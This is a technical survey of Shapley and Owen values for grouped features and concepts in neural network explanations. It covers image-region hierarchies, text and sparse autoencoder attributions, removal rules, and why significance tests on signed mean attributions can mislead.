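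One of the two scores can be zero when the other is not. Suppose f = x₁x₃(1 − x₄), with the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. Adding features 1 and 2 changes the output only if feature 3 is present and feature 4 is absent. The generalised Shapley value of {1, 2} is 1/6, but its group total is zero because the quotient game always adds features 3 and 4 together.

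The misprint may not have affected Wang and colleagues' results for bonds, which come from a separate algorithm for decision trees that does not use the formula. At each split, this algorithm takes a weighted average of the two child nodes' values, subtracts the parent's value, and multiplies the difference by the share of samples that reach the split. If node values are sample averages and the weights are the children's shares of the parent's samples, the difference is always zero. It is therefore unclear what the published bond scores measure. The paper's test statistic does not depend on this algorithm, so an analyst could still apply the statistic to correctly computed group totals.

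### Does the choice of score change conclusions?

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four ways to divide credit among AI agents that work as a team. The teams had four to six agents, all based on language models, and worked on planning, office, research and programming tasks. Besides Shapley values and Owen values, the study used two other scores:

- Leave-one-out is the change in performance when one agent is removed from the full team.
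- The Myerson value is a Shapley value that takes into account which agents are connected in a communication network.

Shapley, Owen and Myerson values mostly ranked the agents alike, with average rank correlations between 0.76 and 1. Leave-one-out agreed less closely with Shapley values, at 0.66 to 0.82, but used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. On the office tasks, the correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley values was only 0.10 to 0.50. Two agents in these teams had the same role, so removing one made little difference to the full team, although either was useful in a smaller team.

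The zebra classifier has the same kind of redundancy. Removing one stripes patch from the full image does not change the score, so leave-one-out gives each stripes patch 0, while the mane gets 1. Removing both stripes patches lowers the score to 0, so the stripes group gets 1. Grouping redundant features together fixes this, but two groups that can replace each other would still both get 0.

In Lu and colleagues' study, the scores ranked agents differently, but modifying the highest-ranked agents first gave nearly the same results whichever score they used. It mattered more whether they removed an agent or replaced its language model with another. In teams with a central coordinator, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents, while replacement spread it more evenly.

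This is limited evidence about group scores, because the study ranked individual agents. Rank correlations are also coarse in such small teams. With five agents, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

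## What counts as a concept group inside a neural network

In Owen's theory, the players and their groups are given. For a neural network, an analyst has to choose them and decide what it means for a group to be absent. Most published work uses regions of an image, spans of text, or units and directions in the network's internal layers.

| Player | What finds it | Who names it | How to remove it |
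|---|---|---|---|
| Image region | Segmentation software or a fixed grid | A person who looks at the region | Cover it with grey, an average colour, noise or invented background |
| Word or phrase | A grammatical parser | Nobody needs to, since it is already language | Delete it or substitute another word |
| Concept activation vector (a direction in a layer) | Training on labelled examples, or clustering | Whoever chose the examples, or a person who looks at matching image patches | Set the concept's strength to zero, or cover the matching pixels |
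| Concept bottleneck unit | The model's designers | The designers, before training | Replace its value with values from other inputs |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A second network trained on the layer's activity | A person or language model that reads the texts where it is most active | Set it to zero, or subtract its contribution |

Labeling image regions helps readers, and it also makes it possible to average a concept's credit over many images. A region in one photograph has no counterpart in the next until someone labels both "stripes". Bottleneck units and autoencoder features don't need this matching because they keep their identity from one input to the next.

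### Image regions

The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software cuts an image in half along its longer side, then halves each half, and so on, whatever the image shows. ShapBPT, the method from Rashid and colleagues, replaces this grid with a tree that follows the colours of the image:

1. Every pixel starts as its own region.
2. For each pair of neighbouring regions, the software considers the region they would form together and multiplies its squared colour range, its area and the square root of its perimeter. It merges the pair with the smallest product.
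3. It repeats this until one region covers the whole image. The record of merges is a tree in which every region has two parts.

The area term keeps the tree balanced. In a test on 100 photographs, leaving out the colour term lowered the best overlap between the explanation and the object's true outline by 24%, compared with 4% for the perimeter term.

The calculation then runs down the tree from the total, v(N) − v(∅). To split a region T into its parts T₁ and T₂ when the regions in Q are already present, the software runs the model on Q ∪ T₁ and on Q ∪ T₂. The credit for T₁ is the average of what it adds before and after T₂:

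½ [ v(Q ∪ T₁) − v(Q) ] + ½ [ v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q ∪ T₂) ].

The software can then split each part in the same way, with and without its sibling. When it has used up its budget of model runs, it divides the credit of each unsplit region equally among that region's pixels, so the order of splitting affects the result. In the paper's main text, regions with the most credit have priority, but the pseudocode orders them by their weight in the average, which can change which regions are split.

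Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with SHAP's grid, with LIME (which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding segments) and with five methods based on the network's internal signals, such as GradCAM. The seven tasks, each with 274 to 621 images, included classifying photographs, detecting objects and finding defects in hazelnuts. Some scores measured how fast the model's output rose or fell as the most credited pixels appeared or disappeared, and others measured the overlap with the object's outline. ShapBPT did best on average, and with 100 model runs it beat most of the other methods, some of which used 1,000.

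In a user study, 20 graduate students each ranked four explanations for four images. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, GradCAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the grid in 6%. Only the difference between ShapBPT and the grid was clearly significant. The p-values for ShapBPT against GradCAM and LIME were 0.08 and 0.09.

Overlap with an object's outline is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because a classifier may rely on the background or on only one part of the object. One of the seven tasks avoids this problem by using an artificial model whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. ShapBPT also beat the grid on this task at every budget tested. But this model is additive, so Shapley values and Owen values are the same for any grouping once the splitting is complete. The result therefore shows that the colour tree finds the object with fewer model runs,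 but not that it divides credit for interactions better.

O-Shap uses the model's own scores to build the hierarchy. As Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, describe it, the method has four steps:

1. An edge detector finds sharp changes in brightness, and the areas enclosed by edges become the smallest segments.
2. The software shows the model each segment alone, with the rest of the image set to a mean value, and records the score.
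3. It merges neighbouring segments with similar scores into larger ones, and repeats this until one segment covers the image, usually after four or five levels.
4. It computes Owen values down the hierarchy, level by level.

The merging is meant to guarantee that if the model recognises an object in a segment, it also recognises the object in any larger segment that contains it. The proof assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores. This is false for the zebra classifier from earlier sections, where stripes and mane score 0 separately and 1 together. Scores for isolated segments can also be a poor guide to grouping. In the same example, every patch scores 0 alone, so the scores give O-Shap no basis for merging the two stripes patches before merging one of them with the mane.

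Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with six other methods on ImageNet photographs whose object outlines are known. The table shows three of the seven methods, including h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method.

| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Agreement between the credit and the object's location | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
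| Agreement with the object's bounding box | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 |

O-Shap does clearly better on outlines but worse than both of the others on bounding boxes. The evidence that its segments are better than a grid or ordinary colour segments is mainly example heat maps. Neither 2026 paper tests the other's method.

The reported running times also don't match the stated complexity. Zhou and colleagues put O-Shap's complexity between n² and n³ for n pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so even n² means about 2.5 billion model runs, too many to finish in the reported 2.5 seconds. The software must have used a shortcut, such as stopping at segments instead of pixels. From 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels, O-Shap's time grew tenfold and SHAP's only 2.6-fold, although Zhou and colleagues describe SHAP's growth as exponential.

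### Why Segment Anything masks fit poorly

Colour and edges are crude guides to what people would call an object. The Segment Anything Model outlines objects much better, even kinds that were not in its training data, so its masks look like natural groups for Owen values.

Rashid and colleagues explain that the masks from the model's automatic mask generator neither divide the image into separate groups nor form a hierarchy. The generator produces a flat list of proposals and discards some near-duplicates by comparing their bounding boxes, but the remaining masks can still share many pixels. The list also does not record which mask is part of which, such as a wheel within a car.

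An earlier method, Explain Any Concept, avoids the problem by treating each mask as a player and computing ordinary Shapley values once, but it cannot recover an important detail that the first set of masks misses. Rashid and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, painting the masks onto the image from largest to smallest, so that each pixel belongs to the last mask painted over it, and then merging neighbours into a tree. ShapBPT needs the tree because it splits groups repeatedly. Owen's original two-step value would need only the painted masks and a group for the unpainted pixels.

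### Words and phrases

Language has a built-in hierarchy, since words form phrases and phrases form clauses. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) applied Owen values to text and long documents. *SCAR* (2025) uses a parser to divide a language model's response into nested spans and computes their Owen values to assign each span a share of the reward during training.

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, which instead assigns credit to individual words in the prompt. ConceptX uses a parser to pick out content words, such as nouns and verbs. It ranks them by their number of connections in ConceptNet, a large database of relations between everyday concepts, and usually keeps them all. It removes a word by deleting it or by replacing it with either an antonym or a neutral word suggested by GPT-4o mini. Function words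 such as "the" and "not" always stay.

The value function has to turn a whole written response into one number. ConceptX uses

v(S) = cos( e(response to the prompt with only the words in S), e(target) ),

where e is a separate model that represents a text as a list of 384 numbers, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The target can be the model's original response, a reference text, or an aspect such as "harmful". The credit therefore measures which words bring the response closer in meaning to the target, as judged by e, and not which words make the model more confident.

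ConceptX samples sets of words and scores each word by the average v of the sets that contain it minus the average v of the sets that do not. The score is inspired by the Shapley value but is not necessarily one. If every set is equally likely to be sampled, the score estimates the Banzhaf value, and the words' scores need not add up to the total. ConceptX does not group words, but an analyst could group related words and apply Owen's formula to the same v.

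Amara and colleagues tested the credits by editing prompts. Without a defence, the model Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 46.3% of 1,113 attack prompts. Deleting the word with the most credit lowered this to 24.2%, compared with 38.3% for a random word and 31.2% for the top word from TokenSHAP, which credits all words. Deleting the word that GPT-4o mini chose when asked lowered it slightly further, to 23.3%.

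Ignoring function words can make an attribution method miss words that affect the prediction. In a test on film reviews with the model Gemma-3-4B, deleting the word TokenSHAP ranked highest changed the predicted sentiment by 0.333, while deleting the top word from ConceptX with neutral substitutes changed it by 0.252. Amara and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's reliance on words such as "not" and "without", to which ConceptX can never assign importance.

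### Directions and bottleneck units

Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers. A concept activation vector is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a concept, so that inputs with more stripes, for example, lie further along it. Researchers can find one from labelled examples of the concept. Methods without labels group the network's responses to image patches by clustering or matrix factorisation, and people then have to recognise what the patches have in common. ConceptSHAP, one of these methods, scores the resulting concepts with Shapley values.

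Directions are harder to separate than regions. Suppose the directions for "stripes" and "mane" each have length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them, and an input lies exactly along the "mane" direction. Projecting out the "stripes" direction also removes 0.6², or 36%, of the input's strength along "mane", even though the analyst lists the two as separate concepts.

A concept bottleneck model needs no search for concepts, because its designers make it predict named concepts first and then base its final answer on them. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) shows the Shapley importance of such concepts for nodes in a later layer. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) instead treats a network's own neural units as the players and gives them credit whether or not anyone can say what they represent.

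### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands. These features are natural players, but very little work has applied Shapley values to them, and no study appears to have computed Owen values for groups of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed described their October 2026 study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, as the first systematic application of SHAP to such features.

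Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a film review was positive from 32,768 features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They used SHAP to divide each probe's output among the features, giving each feature a credit. To check these credits, they changed 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The size of a feature's average credit was weakly related to the size of its effect, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The sign of the credit did not predict the direction of the effect.

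This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. The credits explain the probe, while the interventions test GPT-2, which may not use the same information. The average credit is also a signed mean. For the linear probe, it equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average in 2,000 evaluation sentences and its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so with enough sentences the difference would approach zero for every feature, however much the probe relied on it. The sign of the average credit is therefore mostly due to chance, which could explain why it failed to predict direction. Credits for individual sentences do not have this problem. They predicted direction better, but still weakly, with an average correlation of 0.14 for the linear probe among active features.

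The study also edited sentences in known ways. When the edit added a positive or negative clause, SHAP credits helped identify the changed features, with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the edit deleted the only emotional word, the score was 0.52. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion shifts many features slightly, so none stands out. If so, a group total might reveal changes that individual credits don't, but nobody has tested this.

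*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) links features that tend to be active in the same samples, divides the resulting network into communities, and discards those with fewer than four features, leaving 814 clusters. These clusters omit the discarded features, so they do not meet Owen's requirement that the groups include every player. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead has a language model describe each feature in one sentence, based on the texts where it is most active. Its clustering prompt requires every feature to be in exactly one cluster, as Owen's formula requires.

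How much the grouping matters depends on how strongly features interact. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them, and tested how well the sum of individual effects predicted the change in the model's behaviour. The sum left some variation unexplained in all 57 settings, but often only a little. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was 2%, compared with 12% when they replaced the features with random rotations of the same directions.

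Ma and colleagues found that adding effects for pairs of features raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour from 0.978 to 0.996. Group totals and sums of individual Shapley values differ only because of interactions among three or more players, so this result suggests that the two scores would often be close for features like these, although the study did not compute either.

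### Unnamed parts and overlapping concepts

A list of concepts rarely covers everything in an input. If an analyst names only the stripes in the zebra photograph, for example, the mane is left unnamed. The simplest fix is to put everything unnamed in a remainder group, but the analyst can also keep it always present or always absent.

| Treatment of the unnamed part | Credit for stripes | Credit for the unnamed part |
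|---|---|---|
| A player of its own | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always present | 1 | None |
| Always absent | 0 | None |

All three treatments occur in practice. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model in which some information bypasses the named concepts through a side channel. The paper scores all the concepts together as one coalition to compare them with that channel. ConceptX keeps function words permanently present. Ma and colleagues do the same with unselected features and the part of the layer's activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. *MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based method for finding redundant features, sets removed autoencoder features to zero and passes on only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the part it fails to reproduce is always absent.

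A remainder group shows how much of the prediction the named concepts leave unexplained. But the totals for the named concepts depend on how finely the analyst divides the remainder. If the score requires stripes, a mane and grass, stripes get 1/2 of the credit when mane and grass form one remainder group, and 1/3 when each has its own group. Naming one more concept can therefore change the credit for stripes without any change in the model.

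Overlaps are harder to repair. If a patch shows both "stripes" and "leg", the analyst can assign it to one of the two, which is arbitrary, or make "striped leg" a third group. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of overlapping concepts, and the credit for a combination does not belong to any single concept.

Explain Any Concept treats whole masks as players. This is mathematically valid, but when masks overlap, the shared pixels can add to the credit of both. Suppose the shared area of two masks is enough to give the full score of 1. Each mask then scores 1 alone, and the two together also score 1, so each gets a credit of 1/2. If the shared area were its own group, it would get 1 and the rest of each mask would get nothing. *LCE* (Kong, Gong and Wang, 2024) applies the same approach to breast ultrasound scans and discards the smaller of two masks when they overlap by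 more than 90%. This removes near-duplicates, but the problem remains for masks that overlap by 80%.

Concepts that share no pixels, such as stripes and manes, can still be correlated, and their totals can then depend on the removal rule.

### Errors from removing a concept

Kong and colleagues found a clear case in which blacking out parts of an image fails to remove their influence. In ultrasound scans, benign tumours look much like the black patches often used to hide parts of an image, and the classifier gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of being benign. If it gives a real scan a 98% probability of being benign, the attributions of all the regions sum to only v(N) − v(∅) = 0.02, and the tumour will seem almost irrelevant to the diagnosis.

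Kong and colleagues replaced the black pixels with random ones that had the same mean and variance as the dataset. This removes the resemblance to a tumour, but a scan with patches of noise is still unlike anything the model saw in training. ShapBPT's grey and O-Shap's mean colour carry a similar risk. Running the model on a fully masked input is a quick first check, because a confident prediction means the mask itself is influencing the output. Collecting more scans would not remove the error from masking, which has the same cause in every image and could therefore make a test result significant without a real effect.

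Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting a concept to zero inside a network may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and may produce internal states that no real input would cause. They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable for judging explanations. Their argument also applies to Owen values, since almost every v(S) is computed by deleting the concepts outside S.

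Kumar and Ahuja prefer to test whether an explanation contains enough information to predict the model's output. They criticise earlier versions of this test because the test's own calculations can make up for information the explanation lacks. For example, ConceptSHAP trains an additional two-layer network to reconstruct the layer's activity from the concepts. It also ignores the importance scores shown to users, so it would not detect wrong scores. Their alternative, SURF, uses a simple linear calculation that includes the importance scores and checks the output for every class. When they replaced increasing amounts of an explanation with random content, only SURF consistently rated it as less faithful. By this measure, many methods that find visually convincing concepts in image classifiers give unfaithful explanations. The comparison covers only the final layer, where a linear calculation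 is most natural, so it does not show how well concepts from earlier layers would do.

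## What it means for a group to have zero importance

A test of whether stripes matter to a classifier needs an exact statement of what it means for them not to matter. Let φ_B(x) be the total of group B at the input x. There are at least four candidates for the null hypothesis:

- Zero signed mean: E[φ_B(X)] = 0, so positive and negative credits balance across the inputs.
- Zero mean absolute attribution: E|φ_B(X)| = 0. Absolute values are never negative, so the credit must be zero for practically every input. The mean square is zero under the same condition.
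- No gain in accuracy: the other groups can predict the real outcome as well as all the groups together.
- Independence: the presence of the concept carries no information about the model's prediction f(X).

None of these conditions implies another, except that zero mean absolute attribution implies a zero signed mean. In the examples below, x₁ is the only feature in its group and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, s is an independent coin flip, and the credits use marginal removal.

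| Model and data | Zero signed mean | Zero mean absolute attribution | No gain in accuracy | Prediction independent of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁, and the outcome is x₁ | True | False | False | False |
| f = x₁, but the outcome is unrelated to x₁ | True | False | True | False |
| f = x₂ − x₁, where x₂ = s + x₁ and the outcome is s | True | False | False | True |
| f = x₂, where x₂ always equals x₁ and the outcome is x₂ | True | True | True | False |

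The second model relies on a useless feature, as an overfitted model might. In the third, x₁ could be a watermark that brightens some images. The model subtracts the watermark from the brightness x₂ to recover s, so its predictions are independent of the watermark even though it needs the watermark to make them. The fourth model does not use x₁, but its predictions always match x₁ because the two features are identical.

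Some of these answers depend on further choices. Under conditional removal, x₁ would get credit in the last row. It would also get credit under SAGE and SPVIM. Whitehouse and colleagues describe both methods as computing Shapley values for a game where v(S) is the best predictive performance achievable with the features in S. They average the gain in performance over all coalitions, including those without x₂, where x₁ is useful.

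The signed mean is zero in every row. This happens for every model and every group if the explained inputs and the background data come from the same distribution.

### Why the credits cancel

A group's signed mean, like a single feature's, is its total in the averaged game, where the value of each coalition S is the average of v(S) over the explained inputs. Under conditional removal, every coalition has the same value in this game, so the signed mean is zero.

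Under marginal removal, the average of v(S) can differ from one coalition to another, but the contributions still cancel:

1. Let X be a random explained input and X′ an independent background input from the same distribution. The average of v(S) is a(S) = E[ f(X_S, X′_rest) ].
2. Swapping X and X′ does not change this average, because the two have the same distribution. After the swap, the features in S come from the background and the others from the explained input. The average for S therefore equals the average for its complement: a(S) = a(N \ S).
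3. Take an order in which the players in S arrive before player i and the players in T arrive after. Player i adds a(S ∪ {i}) − a(S).
4. In the reverse order, player i adds a(T ∪ {i}) − a(T). The complement of T ∪ {i} is S, and the complement of T is S ∪ {i}, so this equals a(S) − a(S ∪ {i}), exactly the opposite amount.

Every order is as likely as its reverse, so player i's average contribution is zero.

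The argument also works for Owen values, because an order that keeps each group together still does so when reversed. In the Owen formula, replacing R with the other groups not in R swaps |R| and m − |R| − 1, and replacing T with the group's other features not in T swaps |T| and b − |T| − 1, so neither bracket changes. Individual Owen values and group totals therefore have zero signed means. The generalised Shapley value and the misprinted formula from Wang, Chen and Giudici have the same symmetry.

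A feature's contributions can cancel when the model contains an interaction. An example is f = x₁x₂, where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The averaged game has the value 1/2 for the empty coalition, 1/4 for either feature alone, and 1/2 for both. Each feature therefore contributes −1/4 when added first and +1/4 when added second, which average to zero.

In the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂, adding x₁ to either coalition changes the value by 2(x₁ − mean of x₁), so this is its credit. If there are three inputs, with x₁ = 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the credits are −4, −2 and 6, which add up to zero. Replacing the coefficient 2 with 200 would make the credits a hundred times larger, but they would still add up to zero. More generally, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's credit under marginal removal is its function's value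 at x minus that function's average (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*).

### What a rejection can mean

Under these conditions, a test of the signed mean cannot detect importance, however large the sample, because its null hypothesis is true whether or not the group is important. If the explained inputs and the background are the same dataset, and the software computes the values exactly, even the sample mean is exactly zero.

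A significant result therefore needs another explanation. One possibility is that the background differs from the explained inputs, as when an analyst explains only zebra photographs against a background of all photographs. For f = 2x₁ + x₂, the signed mean of x₁'s attribution is then twice the difference between the means of x₁ in the two populations. This can be useful because it measures how much x₁ contributes to the difference in average predictions. But a feature with a large coefficient still gets a signed mean of zero if its mean is the same in both populations.

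Approximate algorithms can also shift the mean. To save time, some software uses k-means clustering to replace the background data with a few representative points. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), this changes the value function and therefore the Shapley values that the software is estimating. For example, if f = x² and the inputs are 0, 2, 10 and 12, clustering them into two pairs gives a background of 1 and 11. The average of x² is 62 over the original inputs but 61 over the cluster centres, so the credits average 1 instead of 0. Tree algorithms that weight branches by training counts, instead of running the model on background inputs, can cause similar shifts when features are correlated.

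The third explanation is chance, which can produce a significant result more often than the usual threshold of 0.05 suggests. An ordinary t-test treats the background inputs as fixed and ignores their sampling error. Suppose an analyst explains 2,000 inputs against 100 background inputs from the same population, the sample sizes in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study of sparse autoencoder features. For f = 2x₁ + x₂, the test would reject a zero signed mean for x₁ about 67% of the time. With 20,000 explained inputs and the same background size, it would reject about 89% of the time, because the larger sample makes the test more sensitive to the chance difference between the explained and background means.

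### Fixed baselines are an exception

The swap in the argument above fails when the background is a single fixed baseline, such as a black image. The explained inputs vary, so they cannot have the same distribution as the baseline. Fixed baselines are common for images and text.

With a baseline b, the signed mean of x₁ in f = 2x₁ + x₂ is 2(mean of x₁ − b₁). This is how much the average prediction rises when x₁ takes its actual values instead of b₁. The signed means of all the groups add up to the model's average output minus its output at the baseline, so if those two outputs differ, at least one signed mean is nonzero.

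But the result depends on the baseline b. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a linear model that includes gender and a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets a credit of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1. If half the people are men, the signed mean for gender is +5 under the first coding and −5 under the second, although the predictions are the same. A test with enough data would find a significant effect both times, in opposite directions. The signed mean is zero under either coding if the baseline is the average person.

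Sundararajan and Najmi favour the fixed-baseline version, which they call Baseline Shapley, and prove a uniqueness theorem for it. The theorem does not specify which baseline to use. In a linear model without a constant term, zeros represent the absence of a feature exactly. However, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, a 2021 paper on explanation software, notes that choosing zeros for this reason requires knowledge of the model's inner workings that users rarely have.

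A baseline can also make a group's credit zero by construction. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) explains that a zero baseline gives no credit to any feature whose value is zero, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing. With a black baseline, a zebra's black stripes get no credit, so even the mean absolute attribution can't detect them.

A signed mean attribution that is nonzero for one baseline can become zero when averaged over many baselines. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that attributions against a background distribution are the average of the attributions against its individual points. If those points come from the same distribution as the explained inputs, the signed means for the different baselines average to zero.

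### Symmetric credits mistaken for noise

Wang and colleagues test signed means in their study of defaulted bonds. They state two null hypotheses, one that the group's mean score is zero and the other that each member's mean Shapley value is zero. Their chi-square statistic, described in the next section, tests whether all the means in a list are zero, so it can be used for either hypothesis.

One feature in the study, a measure of default probability called PD_2_pd, has credits spread symmetrically around zero, mostly close to it. Wang and colleagues conclude that its large average magnitude might not reflect its true importance. But an important feature can also have credits with this shape. For example, in f = 2x₁ + x₂, if x₁ has a normal distribution, its credits are symmetric around zero and densest there, however large its coefficient is.

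The same reasoning applies to the group results. Short-term default probabilities rank eighth of 16 subgroups by mean absolute attribution but have low significance. Wang and colleagues see this as a warning against features that "contribute heavily but lack meaningful predictive power". The signed mean cannot support this conclusion, because it is calculated without the real outcome. Dropping such a group could make the model worse.

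Wang and colleagues report that financial statements and the broader group of firm characteristics would be insignificant in a test of the group mean, and attribute this to symmetric distributions with wide ranges. They therefore test the members' means jointly. But if the background matches the explained inputs, each member's signed mean is zero as well as the group's, so both null hypotheses are true. The bond scores come from the tree algorithm described earlier, for which the cancellation need not be exact, so a significant result could reflect the algorithm.

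*CLE-SH* avoids the problem partly because it sorts the inputs by feature value into subsets whose distributions differ from that of the full background. It chooses which features to show by comparing mean absolute attributions, in which positive and negative credits do not cancel. When the credits are not normally distributed, it replaces the t-test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which changes the null hypothesis from a mean of zero to symmetry around zero. Suppose f = 10x₁, and x₁ is 1 for a tenth of inputs and 0 for the rest. The credits are then +9 and −1. Their mean is zero, but the Wilcoxon test would reject its null hypothesis on the full dataset because nine tenths of the credits are negative.

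Researchers probably omit significance tests more often than they misread them. *CLE-SH* surveyed 33 biomedical papers from one week in April 2024 that used machine learning and SHAP. Only one applied statistics to the SHAP values, and it did so for a principal component analysis rather than to check the results.

### When zero credit means that the model ignores a group

The mean square avoids cancellation, and its null hypothesis has a clear meaning if the groups are independent. In that case, the model's output is a constant plus separate parts for each group and each interaction between groups. As Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, explain, the Shapley value divides each part equally among the groups involved, and the variances of the parts add up to the total variance. The mean square for a group B is therefore

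E[φ_B(X)²] = Σ V_R / |R|²,

where R runs over all sets of groups that include B, V_R is the variance of the part that belongs to exactly those groups, and |R| is the number of groups in R. No term can be negative. The sum is zero only if every part that involves B has zero variance, which means that the model's output does not depend on B.

This equivalence can fail when groups are dependent. Let f = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under marginal removal, x₁ gets zero credit at both inputs that occur. At (1, 1), for example, its contribution is 1/2 when it is added first and −1/2 when it is added second, which average to zero. But f still depends on x₁, since its output is 2 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 1).

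An exact nonzero total under marginal removal proves that the model uses the group somewhere, because a group that the model ignores everywhere has a total of zero for every input. Estimated totals are rarely exactly zero, so confidence intervals for the mean absolute value and the mean square need their own methods.

### The impossibility theorem

Knowing that a model uses a feature somewhere is much less than knowing how the model responds to it near a given input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that many attributions cannot reliably answer the second kind of question. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

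- Completeness: the credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background data.
- Linearity, in a narrower sense than Shapley's axiom: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function and its own distribution.

SHAP with marginal removal has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Conditional removal lacks the second property, because it can credit a feature for its correlation with others.

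The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, in which a model's behaviour can change far from the input while staying the same near it. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The background data must include inputs outside the neighbourhood.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions at one input to decide whether a small increase in x₁ would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the rule's guaranteed power (the lowest rate at which it correctly answers yes, over all the models where yes is right) cannot exceed its size (the highest rate at which it wrongly answers yes). A random guess that ignores the attributions can do as well by this standard.

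A feature can get zero credit at an input even if changing it would change the model's output. Suppose x₁ is the only feature and is spread evenly between 0 and 10. At x₁ = 5, the models f = x₁ and f = 5 both predict 5, which is also their average prediction, so x₁ gets zero credit in each. But a small increase in x₁ raises the output of only the first model. The credit at 5 can also take any other value without a change in how the model behaves nearby. For example, lowering the first model's output far from 5 reduces its average prediction, which raises the credit at 5.

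Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features. The same construction works in a model that is additive across groups. A significance test cannot remove this limitation, because the limitation applies even to attributions without sampling error.

Enouen and Liu respond that feature interactions are the underlying problem. They prove that SHAP with conditional removal can be used to answer every question about a class of models if and only if the class has no feature interactions. As a check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data and being wary of SHAP if that model is less accurate than the original. Their result is consistent with the example above, which has no interactions and still fails, because they treat the attribution as a function of the input. A user who could see the credit for every value of x₁ could easily tell the models f = x₁ and f = 5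 apart.

Günther and colleagues show that a lack of interactions does not guarantee an informative explanation when the user sees only some inputs. They call an explanation informative if, beyond what the prediction already reveals, it narrows down the outputs that a model could give on a random sample of other inputs. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP with marginal removal is uninformative for any finite number of explained inputs, even when the model is a sum of trees that each use a single feature. This is because the outputs of such trees can change in tiny regions without affecting the explanation. SHAP is informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, which leaves less room to adjust them independently. An analyst who knows that a model is simple can therefore learn more from the same attributions than one who knows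 nothing about the model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) changes the model instead. Its networks make a prediction from each group of features and output a weighted sum of these predictions, so the credit for each group is part of the calculation. The paper also proves that credits for groups can capture effects that credits for single features cannot. For example, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ is 0 when only one feature is present and 2 when all three are. Single-feature credits that correctly predict the first result must all be zero, so they get the second wrong. Giving a credit of 1 to each of the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} predicts the output for every subset. But these groups share x₂, and Owen's groups cannot overlap, so the result does not carry over to Owen values.

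Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether a slightly higher x₁ would raise the output, one can raise x₁ slightly and run the model again.

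## The chi-square test for grouped Shapley values

Wang and colleagues proposed a test on a table of credits, with a row for each of S explained inputs and a column for each of K groups or features. The test checks whether the column averages are too far from zero to be due to chance. These averages keep the credits' signs, and they are zero by symmetry whenever the explained inputs and the background data come from the same distribution. The test is therefore mainly useful with a fixed baseline, or when the explained inputs are a special population such as zebra photographs.

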